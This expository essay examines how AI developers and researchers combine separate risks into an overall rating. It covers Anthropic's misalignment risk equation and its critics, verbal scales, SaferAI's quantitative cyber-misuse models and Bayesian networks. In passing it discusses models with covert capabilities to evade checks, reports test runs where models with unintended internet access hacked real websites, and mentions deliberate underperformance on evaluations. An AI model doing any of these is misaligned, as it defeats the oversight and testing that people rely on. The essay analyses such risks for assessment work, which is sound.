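| Part of the total | Anthropic's claim about probability or harm | Chance that safeguards prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low | Likely |
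| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unlisted pathways | The threat modelling is sufficient | Not rated separately |
| Engineered misalignment | Risk is low | Not rated separately |

This structure has an advantage over a sum of worst cases, because expected harms add correctly however the pathways are related. If Anthropic had a good estimate of each part, the sum would be a good estimate of the whole. The definitions also put each harm in exactly one part, so none is counted twice.

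In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the equation is an accounting identity, true by definition in the same way that a company's profit always equals its income minus its costs. He doubts that it helps, since nobody knows how to measure the expected harm from each part. The criticism is fair if the equation is meant as evidence that the risk is low, because any level of risk would satisfy it. It is less damaging if the equation is meant as a list of what Anthropic has to estimate.

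### When one assumption supports several factors

Anthropic's first claim, which does not appear in the equation, is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to secretly get around the checks on their behaviour. Many of the other claims rely on it. If a model could hide misaligned plans, the absence of warning signs would be weak evidence that it had none, and the safeguards would be less likely to stop those plans. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges this dependence.

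The dependence makes it risky to estimate each factor separately and then multiply. Suppose Anthropic is 95% confident in its first claim. If the claim is true, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 0.1% and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. If the claim is false, the chance is 5% and they would miss 90%. The average chance is 0.345% and the average fraction missed is 14%, which gives a product of 0.048%. But the correct mean is

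0.95 × 0.1% × 10% + 0.05 × 5% × 90% = 0.23%

of the harm from a full catastrophe, almost five times as much. Reactor engineers make the same mistake if they treat two pumps' failure rates as unrelated when both come from the same records. Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment: if such misalignment had escaped every test, the developer would probably not have prevented its effects either.

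Mowshowitz also gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic's models had unintended open internet access in 141,006 test runs, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review that it began after events at OpenAI.

The claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four arguments. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which researchers tried to create misaligned models, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current ones, and "unlikely" given its tests of their behaviour. Several moderately strong arguments can reasonably support a stronger conclusion, but only if they are sufficiently independent.

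Suppose an assessor starts undecided, at 50%. An "unlikely" argument alone would lower the probability to 20%, and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. These correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and 7 to 13. If the four arguments are independent, the assessor can multiply their odds:

¼ × 7/13 × 7/13 × ¼ ≈ 0.018

This gives a probability of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four arguments are the same evidence in different forms, the probability stays at 20%. If they are independent but there is a 10% chance that hidden capabilities make all of them worthless, the probability is 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 6.6%. A reader can't tell from the four phrases alone which of these figures is closest.

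### Why "very low" became "low"

Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic had also given its model Claude access to internal discussions and asked it to review the draft. Claude wrote that the decision was contested inside the company, with senior people on both sides.

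The rating had stayed the same through earlier increases in risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the danger "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026 with the limited release of Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The update judged separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. It considered six pathways to harm and left out others that depended on general release to customers.

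| Date | Rating of risk from sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

The April rating is the most informative because its qualification shows that Anthropic believed the risk had risen, even though the label stayed the same. If "very low" means anything below 0.1%, the risk could rise from 0.001% to 0.09%, a factor of 90, without changing the label. A reader who saw only the labels would then think that all the increase came between April and August.

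Raising a rating because of uncertainty is sometimes right. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 1% if they are not. With a 5% chance that they are unsound, the mean risk is about 0.06%, six times the 0.01% estimate. This is still "very low" on the illustrative scale, and the mean would become "low" only if the chance that the arguments are unsound reached about 9%. Anthropic was right to consider a higher rating if "very low" assumed that its arguments were sound, but if the rating already allowed for the chance that they were not, raising it counted the same doubt twice.

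If the incidents showed that Anthropic's checks can miss serious misbehaviour, they are a reason to raise the estimates for unlisted pathways and engineered misalignment as well. Changing one word in the final rating does not show which parts of the total risk have increased.

### A term that sets a floor

The debate over the eight listed pathways may not have mattered to the total. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". Expected harm cannot be negative, so the total can't be smaller than any one of its parts. If that rating is right, the total is at least "low" even with zero risk from all eight pathways. Mowshowitz makes this point and finds it hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that "very low" was probably still justified.

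Anthropic's ratings would be consistent if it meant "low" as an upper bound. On the illustrative scale, "no higher than low" would mean anything from zero to 1%, which is compatible with a total of "very low". But the same word would then be an estimate in one part of the argument and a limit in another. That ambiguity also made the EPA's "plausible upper bounds" hard to interpret.

Anthropic justifies leaving engineered misalignment out of its detailed analysis by rating the risk "low". Nuclear engineers drop minor hazards only after checking that they are small compared with the rest of the risk. Anthropic's arguments supported a rating of "very low" for the pathways it did analyse, so if the ratings are estimates on one scale, the omitted risk could be the larger of the two. For example, if engineered misalignment were at 0.3% and the listed pathways at 0.05%, the detailed analysis would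 cover only a seventh of the two risks combined.

The unlisted pathways get even less analysis, since Anthropic claims only that its threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, borrowing an argument from machine learning, where researchers judge a model on examples it has not seen in training. A developer that designed its defences with eight pathways in mind has, in effect, trained on them. Its success against those eight would be good evidence about unlisted pathways only if it had prepared its defences without knowing which eight it would face. This objection is stronger than the usual one that a list might be incomplete, because it also challenges treating the listed pathways as a sample of all the others.

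Cybersecurity is another gap in the overall rating. Anthropic does not include cyberattacks among its main catastrophic threats, an omission Mowshowitz calls odd, although incidents in cybersecurity tests led the company to raise its misalignment rating. OpenAI does have a threshold for cybersecurity, so a "low" rating from one company may cover different dangers from a "low" rating from another.

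### Do several "lows" make a "low"?

Ratings in words leave out information that an assessor needs to add risks together. On the illustrative scale, a "low" risk could be 0.1% or nearly 1%. The table shows the totals when several low risks are added. The middle column uses 0.32% for each risk, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 1%.

| Number of "low" risks | Smallest possible total | Total if each is 0.32% | Upper limit of the total |
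|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.32% (low) | 1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.95% (low) | 3% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.3% (medium) | 4% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 2.5% (medium) | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.2% (medium) | 10% |

You can't tell from the labels alone whether two to nine "low" risks add up to "low" or "medium", but ten always add up to at least "medium".

Multiplying probabilities described in words makes the range of possible results much wider. Suppose an assessor calls each of three factors "small", meaning between 2% and 10%. Their product could be anywhere from 0.0008% to 0.1%, a 125-fold range. Anthropic's equation multiplies three factors and then adds the results, so it has the problems of both operations. Probability words are also vague unless defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as any probability up to 10%.

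The best-known criticism of verbal scales is risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A *risk matrix* is a grid with probability bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each square has a rating, usually shown by colour. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. They also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes give a higher rating to the smaller risk.

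A simple risk matrix might treat a probability of 10% or more as high and a severity of 1,000 deaths or more as high. It might then rate a hazard "low" if neither is high, "medium" if one is and "high" if both are. This matrix would rate a 9% chance of 900 deaths "low" and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths "medium". The expected number of deaths is 81 for the first and one for the second, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order.

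Cox showed that risk matrices perform worst when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks probably follow this pattern, since misuse that harms a few people is much more common than a catastrophe. Anthropic's reports don't include a matrix, but the EU code allows one. Cox was mainly concerned with ranking hazards. Adding risks is even harder than ranking them, because it requires knowing their sizes as well as their order.

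### Taking the highest rating

A developer that rates risks in words instead of numbers can use the highest rating as the overall rating, which avoids having to add them up. OpenAI did this under an earlier version of its framework. In 2024, it rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and "low" for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. The overall rating was therefore "medium", and it would have been the same if only one of the four ratings had been "medium", or if all four had.

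The error from this rule has a limit. If all the risks use the same unit and none exceeds the highest one, then

highest risk ≤ total ≤ *n* × highest risk

where *n* is the number of risks. With eight risks, the highest is therefore no more than eight times too low as an estimate of the total. When each band on the scale is ten times as wide as the one below, and there are no more than ten risks, the correct rating for the total is either the same as the highest rating or one step above it.

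Using the highest individual rating as the overall rating may be accurate enough for a rough summary, especially when one risk is much larger than the others. If one risk is 0.73% and seven others are 0.01% each, the total is 0.8%, and the largest risk makes up more than nine-tenths of it. But if all eight are 0.7%, the total is 5.6%, and the highest individual rating, "low", is one step below the correct overall rating.

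The more serious fault of using the highest individual rating as the overall rating is that it ignores new risks unless they exceed the current highest. A developer could start with one "low" risk and add seven more "low" risks over several years without changing its overall rating. Adding upper bounds has the opposite fault, since every new risk category raises the total, even if it covers no new risk. For a regulator concerned about several dangers growing at once, taking the highest rating is more dangerous because it gives no warning.

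The rule also works only if a rating means the same thing in every category. OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cybersecurity describe different abilities. A "High" in one need not imply the same expected harm as a "High" in the other, so the ability with the higher rating could be the less dangerous one.

### Are numbers any better?

Developers can reply that numbers would look more precise than they are. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so a risk of "0.23%" would be a judgement that looks like a measurement. People might also quote the figure without the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz would be inclined to rate the overall misalignment risk "medium", but does not think the rating words have strict definitions and says the conclusion is therefore partly a matter of feel. Mowshowitz still calls the reports valuable, because Anthropic revealed many problems that it had no obligation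 to disclose.

Assessors can avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.23% by publishing a range. "Probably between 0.05% and 1%" shows a twentyfold uncertainty, and readers can still add it to other ranges. Publishing a numerical definition for each rating word would achieve much the same.

A second reply is that dividing the risk is useful even if nobody can fill in the numbers. Anthropic's equation has separate terms for unlisted pathways and for engineered misalignment, so critics can see that both have little support. Mowshowitz could identify the floor only because Anthropic had rated engineered misalignment separately instead of making a single overall judgement. This is the best case for the August method, but it supports using the method to find weak points, not to reach a total.

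### What outside reviewers checked

METR, which had reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests, also reviewed Anthropic's ratings for automated research. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with the February rating of "very low" because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence Anthropic relied on, a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic's summary of the survey also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating.

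METR reviewed one rating, not how Anthropic combines several, but two of its findings matter for an overall rating. Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If full automation carried a 0.05% risk and partial automation another 0.3%, a "very low" rating based only on full automation would miss most of the risk. METR also found that a rating can be correct but poorly supported. Anthropic's summary table shows the same "very low" whether the evidence is strong or weak, but weaker evidence leaves more room for the true risk to be high and so usually implies a higher mean.

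METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the speed of AI progress, while the rating concerns expected harm. So a developer can't calculate its total risk by counting the thresholds its models have crossed.

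For that review, METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The part of the August assessment that explicitly adds separate risks together therefore received much less outside scrutiny than the part on automated research.

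## How numerical AI risk models combine their scenarios

Some researchers use numbers instead of verbal ratings, estimating every step from an AI system to a harm and calculating the expected damage. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a six-step method for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors and estimate those factors for a world without AI. They then pick tests of AI ability that bear on each factor, ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had a model that passed those tests, and combine the answers. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues treated SaferAI's method as one of two leading proposals for modelling AI risk.

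For deliberate misuse, the method calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

### From ranges to a distribution

The sixth step, combining the answers, starts with the experts' ranges. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between them. Analysts then fit a curve to these figures. For a probability they use a beta distribution, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%. For a quantity they use a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, a highest value *b* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

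Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminal groups of about ten people each break into small and medium-sized firms, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the most likely number of such groups is 10, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th of 40. Each group most likely makes 200 attempts a year, with a 5th percentile of 75 and a 95th of 500.

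The analysts combine such factors by *Monte Carlo simulation*. On each run, a computer draws one value for every factor from its curve and multiplies them. After thousands of runs, the results form a distribution, and the analysts can read its mean and percentiles directly. PERT curves that roughly match the two ranges above have means of 18 groups and 260 attempts, and they give these results:

| Method | Attacks per year |
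|---|---|
| Multiply the two best guesses | 2,000 |
| Mean of the product | about 4,700 |
| 95th percentile of the product | about 13,000 |
| Multiply the two 95th percentiles | 20,000 |

The simulation avoids compounded conservatism because when it draws a very high value for one factor, it usually draws an ordinary value for the other. It also avoids the opposite error of multiplying best guesses, which here gives a result less than half the mean.

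On each run, the computer takes all its values from one expert, chosen at random, so that a pessimist's figures stay together. If one expert expects 10 attacks with a 1% chance of success and another expects 40 with a 4% chance, their forecasts are 0.1 and 1.6 successes, which average 0.85. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give 25 attacks with a 2.5% chance of success, or about 0.63 successes.

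### Gates for alternative routes

Modeling the chance of success takes more structure, because an attack has several steps, some of which can be done in more than one way. SaferAI arranges these steps in a network with three kinds of junction. At an AND gate, the attacker must complete every step. At an OR gate, the attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work. At a CHOICE gate, taking one route rules out the others.

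For an OR gate, SaferAI applies the usual formula for at least one of several independent events:

*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *P*ₖ)

where *P*ₖ is the chance that route *k* works and Π means the product over all the routes. Suppose an attacker can get into a firm's network through a software flaw (20%), a deceived employee (10%) or a stolen password (5%). The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684, so the chance of getting in is 31.6%, compared with a simple sum of 35%. If the attacker could try only one route, and chose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the chance would be 14%.

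Once inside, the attacker has to run malicious code, gain administrator privileges and collect valuable data. SaferAI's best guesses for these steps in the ransomware scenario are 50%, 70% and 90%. An AND gate multiplies them, which gives 31.5%. Multiplying that by the 31.6% chance of getting inside gives the whole attack about a 10% chance of success. SaferAI asks for the chance of each step given that the attacker completed the one before, so the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent.

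The order of the calculation matters when routes share steps. Multiplying out each of the three routes separately and then applying the OR formula would give 10.7%, because the formula would treat the shared steps as three independent attempts. SaferAI therefore calculates shared steps once.

In a test of the review process, SaferAI secretly changed the three best guesses to 85%, 90% and 25%. A cybersecurity expert, who knew only that some figures might be false, disagreed with all three. Undetected, the changes would have lowered the product of the three only modestly, from 31.5% to 19%, because two inputs were too high and partly offset the third, which was more than three times too low. A plausible result is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are right.

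The OR formula assumes that the alternative routes are independent. Suppose half of all firms are so well defended that none of the three routes works, while in the other half the routes have a 40%, 20% and 10% chance of working. The averages are still 20%, 10% and 5%, but the chance of getting in is 28.4% instead of the 31.6% given by the formula. Assuming independence therefore tends to make the estimate slightly too high.

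Routes that nobody modelled have the opposite effect. A network can include a *leak term*, the chance that the attacker succeeds by some route outside the model. With a leak of 5%, the chance of getting in becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.684, or 35%. Leaving out the leak term matters more when the listed routes are unlikely. If three routes have a chance of 0.1% each and the leak is 0.3%, including the leak doubles the total. SaferAI acknowledges that the term is important but sets it to zero for simplicity.

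### Uncertain averages and extreme years

The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, such as the average damage per attack, not how much damage varies between attacks. If 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $2 million. An expert who pictured typical attacks would say $1 million, perhaps with a narrow range, and miss half the expected damage. The method's developers warn that it therefore probably underestimates total risk when losses are fat-tailed, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The PERT curve adds to the problem because it has a fixed maximum.

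This also limits what the final distribution can show. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of a claim the method supports. But the simulation varies only the estimated factors and does not simulate good and bad years. If experts knew for certain that an attack costing $10 billion had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected damage would be exactly $100 million on every run. The simulation would then show no chance of exceeding $1 billion, although the true chance is 1%. An insurer's exceedance curve would include the year in which the attack happens. SaferAI's distribution shows how far the expected damage might be from its estimate, which is useful for a threshold on expected damage but not for one on a single catastrophe.

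### A few scenarios for a whole domain

SaferAI defines a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyberattacks, the lists of attackers, targets and methods it uses give about 560 combinations. Analysts remove the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with. Murray and colleagues kept nine, ranging from amateur invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state.

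Each of the nine models covers a narrow part of cybercrime. To count the ransomware groups, the analysts started with about 700 criminal affiliates and assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size and skill. They narrowed these in turn by assuming that 40% attack smaller firms, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% get in through software flaws, which leaves roughly ten groups. Multiplying the shares also assumes that they are unrelated. If groups that attack smaller firms are especially likely to use software flaws, there are more than ten.

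To compare a few scenarios with a threshold for the whole domain, SaferAI proposes working out how the scenarios relate to the wider category and scaling the threshold to match. For example, if the chosen scenarios account for 40% of expected damage, a domain-wide limit of $10 billion a year becomes $4 billion for them. But nobody has measured that share. If it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the right limit could be from $2 billion to $6 billion, and the simulation does not include that uncertainty.

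The selection also makes it hard to extend the estimated effect of AI to the other combinations. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the effect in those nine is probably larger than in a typical cyberattack. But the selection also favours familiar crimes and could miss attacks that only AI makes possible. SaferAI argues that such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, though this argument weakens as models improve.

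### What the cyber study found

Murray and colleagues estimated the damage in each scenario without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI able to solve the hardest tasks in two cybersecurity tests. Expected damage was higher with the October 2025 AI than without AI in seven scenarios and lower in two. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, because AI could write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Estimates for the most capable AI were generally higher still and more uncertain. They probably also reflect today's AI more closely, given the "Critical" cybersecurity rating of OpenAI's Astra model.

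The two decreases, in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, are partly an artefact of how the risk model turns ranges into means. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only in the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. Its answers sometimes had AI tools hindering attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without AI. In the ransomware example, a best guess of 10 groups with a range of 1 to 40 has a mean of about 18. If an estimator raised the best guess to 12 but narrowed the range to 8 to 16, the mean would fall to 12. The risk model would then show a drop of a third, even though the estimator's best guess had risen.

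Where both humans and the language model gave estimates, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these figures were multiplied together, the two estimates of how much AI increases total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. Only nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached took part, so neither set of estimates is a firm standard for judging the other.

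The analysts also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not respond with new defences. Both assumptions raise the estimates. If safeguards stopped half of would-be users, for example, the analysts could halve the estimate. Because the finished estimate mixes these cautious assumptions with incautious ones, such as omitting the leak term, it cannot serve as an upper or a lower bound.

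The researchers do not add the study's nine scenarios together. They could have added the mean damages, but the total would cover only nine kinds of attack. The researchers say that covering more of cybercrime without losing accuracy would take many more models. As they added scenarios, they would also need to avoid counting the same damage twice. For example, in one scenario criminals steal passwords and sell them, and the damage figure includes ransomware attacks by the buyers. A new scenario for ransomware attacks with bought passwords would count that damage again.

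Averaging the proportional increases across scenarios would be a mistake. If AI triples the damage in one scenario from $1 billion to $3 billion and raises it by 10% in another, from $20 billion to $22 billion, the average multiple is 2.05, but total damage rises only 19%, from $21 billion to $25 billion.

### Bands and a report card

A single SaferAI scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* instead tries to cover as many kinds of harm as possible and accepts rougher figures. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and use a ten-level grid to turn each pair of bands into a risk level. They can estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that the AI system has a dangerous ability, the chance that someone misuses that ability if it exists, and the chance that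 the misuse causes harm. For example, chances of 50%, 10% and 2% give a likelihood of 0.1%.

The total is a report card of aggregated risk levels, which assessors can also group by subject for different readers. It covers far more kinds of harm than SaferAI's nine scenarios, but a risk level is much less precise than a dollar figure. The categories overlap on purpose so that assessors miss fewer hazards. Anyone adding the underlying probabilities would first have to remove that overlap.

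The method accounts for dependence mainly when assessors look for hazards. They consider the system's features in pairs, such as knowledge of cybersecurity and access to a company's computers, and ask whether the combination creates a danger that neither creates alone. Thirty features would make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so for larger groups assessors rely on known threats and their own ideas instead of searching exhaustively. This can reveal interactions that a list of separate pathways would miss, but it does not address errors that affect many estimates at once, such as a general underestimate of what the system can do. For closely linked pathways, the suggested tool is a Bayesian network.

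### Bayesian networks for thresholds

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts affect the chances of others. SaferAI's gates form a simple one. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with an earlier proposal by Jackson and others. That proposal uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold, rather than expected damage or a sum over scenarios. A regulator could tie a response to that probability, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network also includes defences, so an assessor can see how strengthening one changes the probability.

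A small network shows how this handles dependence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is much more capable than its tests indicate. If it is, it can write effective malware with probability 80% and help the malware avoid detection with probability 80%. If not, both probabilities are 20%. Each ability then has an overall chance of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. Treating them as independent gives a 10% chance that the model has both, but the correct figure is

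0.2 × 80% × 80% + 0.8 × 20% × 20% = 16%

New evidence also changes the network's estimates. If testers find that the model can write effective malware, the chance that it is much more capable than expected rises from 20% to 50%, and the chance that it can avoid detection rises from 32% to 50%. If an assessor had treated writing malware and avoiding detection as independent abilities, the second figure would still be 32%.

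Whoever builds a Bayesian network must supply a probability for every combination of a fact's causes. A yes-or-no fact with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, while one with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

| Approach | Total | How dependence enters |
|---|---|---|
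| SaferAI | Distribution of expected yearly damage for each scenario | Each step depends on the one before; all factors in a run come from one expert; alternative routes are independent |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Report card of aggregated risk levels | Assessors look for dangerous combinations of features; Bayesian network optional |
| Bayesian network for thresholds | Probability that a threat crosses a threshold | Shared causes and links between facts |

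### The dispute over assumed independence

Jackson and colleagues report in a workshop paper that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. AI abilities tend to improve together, so an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. This criticism comes partly from people who built such risk models, including SaferAI's method and the probabilistic risk assessment for AI.

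The error can be large, as it was for the reactor pumps with a shared failure rate. For example, each of the four factors in a SaferAI scenario might be equally likely to be half its mean or one and a half times its mean. If the factors are independent, the expected damage is the product of the four means, but if one unknown fact makes them all high or all low, the expected damage is (0.5⁴ + 1.5⁴)/2, or about 2.6, times that product.

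SaferAI's method includes some of this dependence. Experts estimate every factor for an AI model with a given test score, so a higher score can raise all the factors together. Each simulation run also draws from a single expert, which keeps that expert's high or low estimates together. But each expert is uncertain about what a test score means in practice, and the simulation draws that uncertainty separately for each factor. The method also leaves out the likelihood that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers.

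The usual reply is that nobody could estimate the missing links between parameters. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that modelling these links can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, and see this as a reason to keep models small. The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert before any questions about correlations.

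That is a good argument against estimating all 45 correlations, but leaving a correlation out sets it to zero, which is also an estimate and, for AI abilities, probably a bad one. An easier solution is to link each factor to a single shared cause, such as the AI model's true level of ability. Ten factors then need ten links instead of 45 correlations.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* identifies one shared cause of error that could outweigh everything else. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model may deliberately underperform. If there is a 10% chance that this has happened, and it would triple the damage in all nine cyber scenarios, the mean total rises by 20%. If it has happened, all nine estimates are a third of what they should be.

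Analysts can also test whether the dispute matters for a particular decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. In the four-factor example, an analyst could run the model once with independent factors and once with fully linked ones. If the independent version gives $1 billion a year, the linked version gives about $2.6 billion. Both results are below a threshold of $5 billion, so the analyst wouldn't need to estimate the correlations. If the threshold were $2 billion, it would fall between the two results, and the decision would depend on the correlations.

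## Checking a total and correcting it

An assessor or reviewer can check most totals with a page of arithmetic if they know which decision the total is for. Under the EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019), assessors plan their work around the decision it will inform. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know whether the risk is below a threshold, but the figures that settle that decision can mislead someone choosing between safeguards, who needs to know which one prevents more harm.

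The check has seven steps:

1. Label every figure as a mean, a percentile or a certain limit.
2. Give each pathway both a mean and an upper figure.
3. Remove overlaps, so that each catastrophe counts under only one pathway.
4. Add the means, then work out the total's upper figure twice, once with independent uncertainties and once with fully linked ones.
5. Add an explicit allowance for pathways that nobody has listed.
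6. State which pathways contribute most to the mean and which to the upper figure.
7. Compare the result with a risk threshold set on the same basis.

### Five pathways with two figures each

Suppose a developer has a risk threshold of 1% a year and lists five pathways, A to E, to the same kind of catastrophe. Pathway A might be misuse by ordinary customers, which the developer has studied closely. Pathways B and C might be forms of sabotage by the model that could turn out to be impossible. The assessor has already removed the overlaps between the pathways.

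| Pathway | Mean | 95th percentile | Share of mean total | Share of upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30% | 0.60% | 77% | 33% |
| B | 0.05% | 0.50% | 13% | 28% |
| C | 0.02% | 0.40% | 5% | 22% |
| D | 0.01% | 0.20% | 3% | 11% |
| E | 0.01% | 0.10% | 3% | 6% |
| Sum | 0.39% | 1.80% | | |

The mean column adds up to well below the threshold, and most of that total comes from A. The upper column adds up to almost twice the threshold, and B and C together account for half of that sum. Jackson and colleagues' research priorities include methods for deciding whether an estimate is a lower, central or upper figure. Until such methods exist, an assessor can at least print both columns.

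Having both figures also makes it easy to check for errors, since a 95th percentile can't be more than 20 times the mean. C and D are at that limit, which is possible only if each is almost certainly harmless, with about a 5% chance of being as dangerous as its upper figure. Describing C as probably harmless, with a risk of 0.40% if that is wrong, is more useful than giving either number alone.

An upper figure from multiplying several cautious factors needs correcting before it goes into the table. Simulation is the best method. For a quicker correction, the Safety Directors Forum recommends using cautious values (about the 95th percentile) for some of the factors, typically two, and means for the rest. In the earlier example of an attack with four uncertain factors, this rule gives about 730 deaths a year, which is too high by a factor of less than three, instead of 27.

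### Bracketing the total

To find the 95th percentile of the total, the assessor needs the full probability distribution for each pathway. Suppose A has a lognormal distribution. B and E each have a 10% chance of being at their upper figures, C and D each have about a 5% chance, and all four are otherwise zero.

If the uncertainties are independent, the 95th percentile of the total is about 0.87%, and the chance that the total exceeds 1% is about 2.4%. If one unknown fact drives all five, the 95th percentile is 1.80%, and the chance of exceeding 1% is 10%. No pattern of dependence could raise the 95th percentile above 1.80% in this example, because B, C, D and E never exceed their upper figures and A exceeds its own only 5% of the time. The mean is 0.39% however the uncertainties depend on each other.

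The threshold lies between 0.87% and 1.80%, so a developer that must be 95% confident of meeting it has to find out whether the evidence that B is harmless relies on the same tests as the evidence for C. If the threshold applied to the mean, the developer wouldn't need to know this.

The allowance for unlisted pathways is harder to justify, because nobody has studied them. The assessor's own record provides some evidence. If pathways discovered after earlier assessments had typically added a quarter to the mean, the allowance here would be about 0.10%, for a mean total of 0.49%. The assessor can also calculate how large the omission would have to be to change the decision. Unlisted pathways would need a mean of 0.61% for the total to reach the threshold, which is over one and a half times the combined mean of the listed pathways. A reader who distrusts the 0.10% can judge whether an omission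 of 0.61% is plausible.

A similar test shows where better estimates would matter. Doubling the mean of E raises the total from 0.39% to 0.40%, while doubling the mean of A raises it to 0.69%. Jackson and colleagues suggest this kind of sensitivity analysis as a partial check on risk models that nobody can test against real catastrophes. It shows which errors would barely change the total, though not whether the estimates are right.

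The published result should include the breakdown as well as the total. Barker, Groom and Hogan, who work on the safety of crewed and uncrewed ships, conclude that an aggregated risk should support the detailed assessments, not replace them. For the five pathways, two sentences would be an adequate summary: "The mean risk is about 0.5% a year, including 0.1% for pathways we have not identified. Without the unidentified pathways, the 95th percentile is between 0.9% and 1.8%, depending mainly on whether B and C share a cause."

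### Matching the threshold to the estimate

A threshold of "1%" is incomplete unless the developer says what it is 1% of and how certain the developer has to be, and developers rarely say either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for ruling out "severe harm" without defining it. The paper recommends that the developer state the most risk it will accept in each field, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep this separate from the test results that serve as warning signs.

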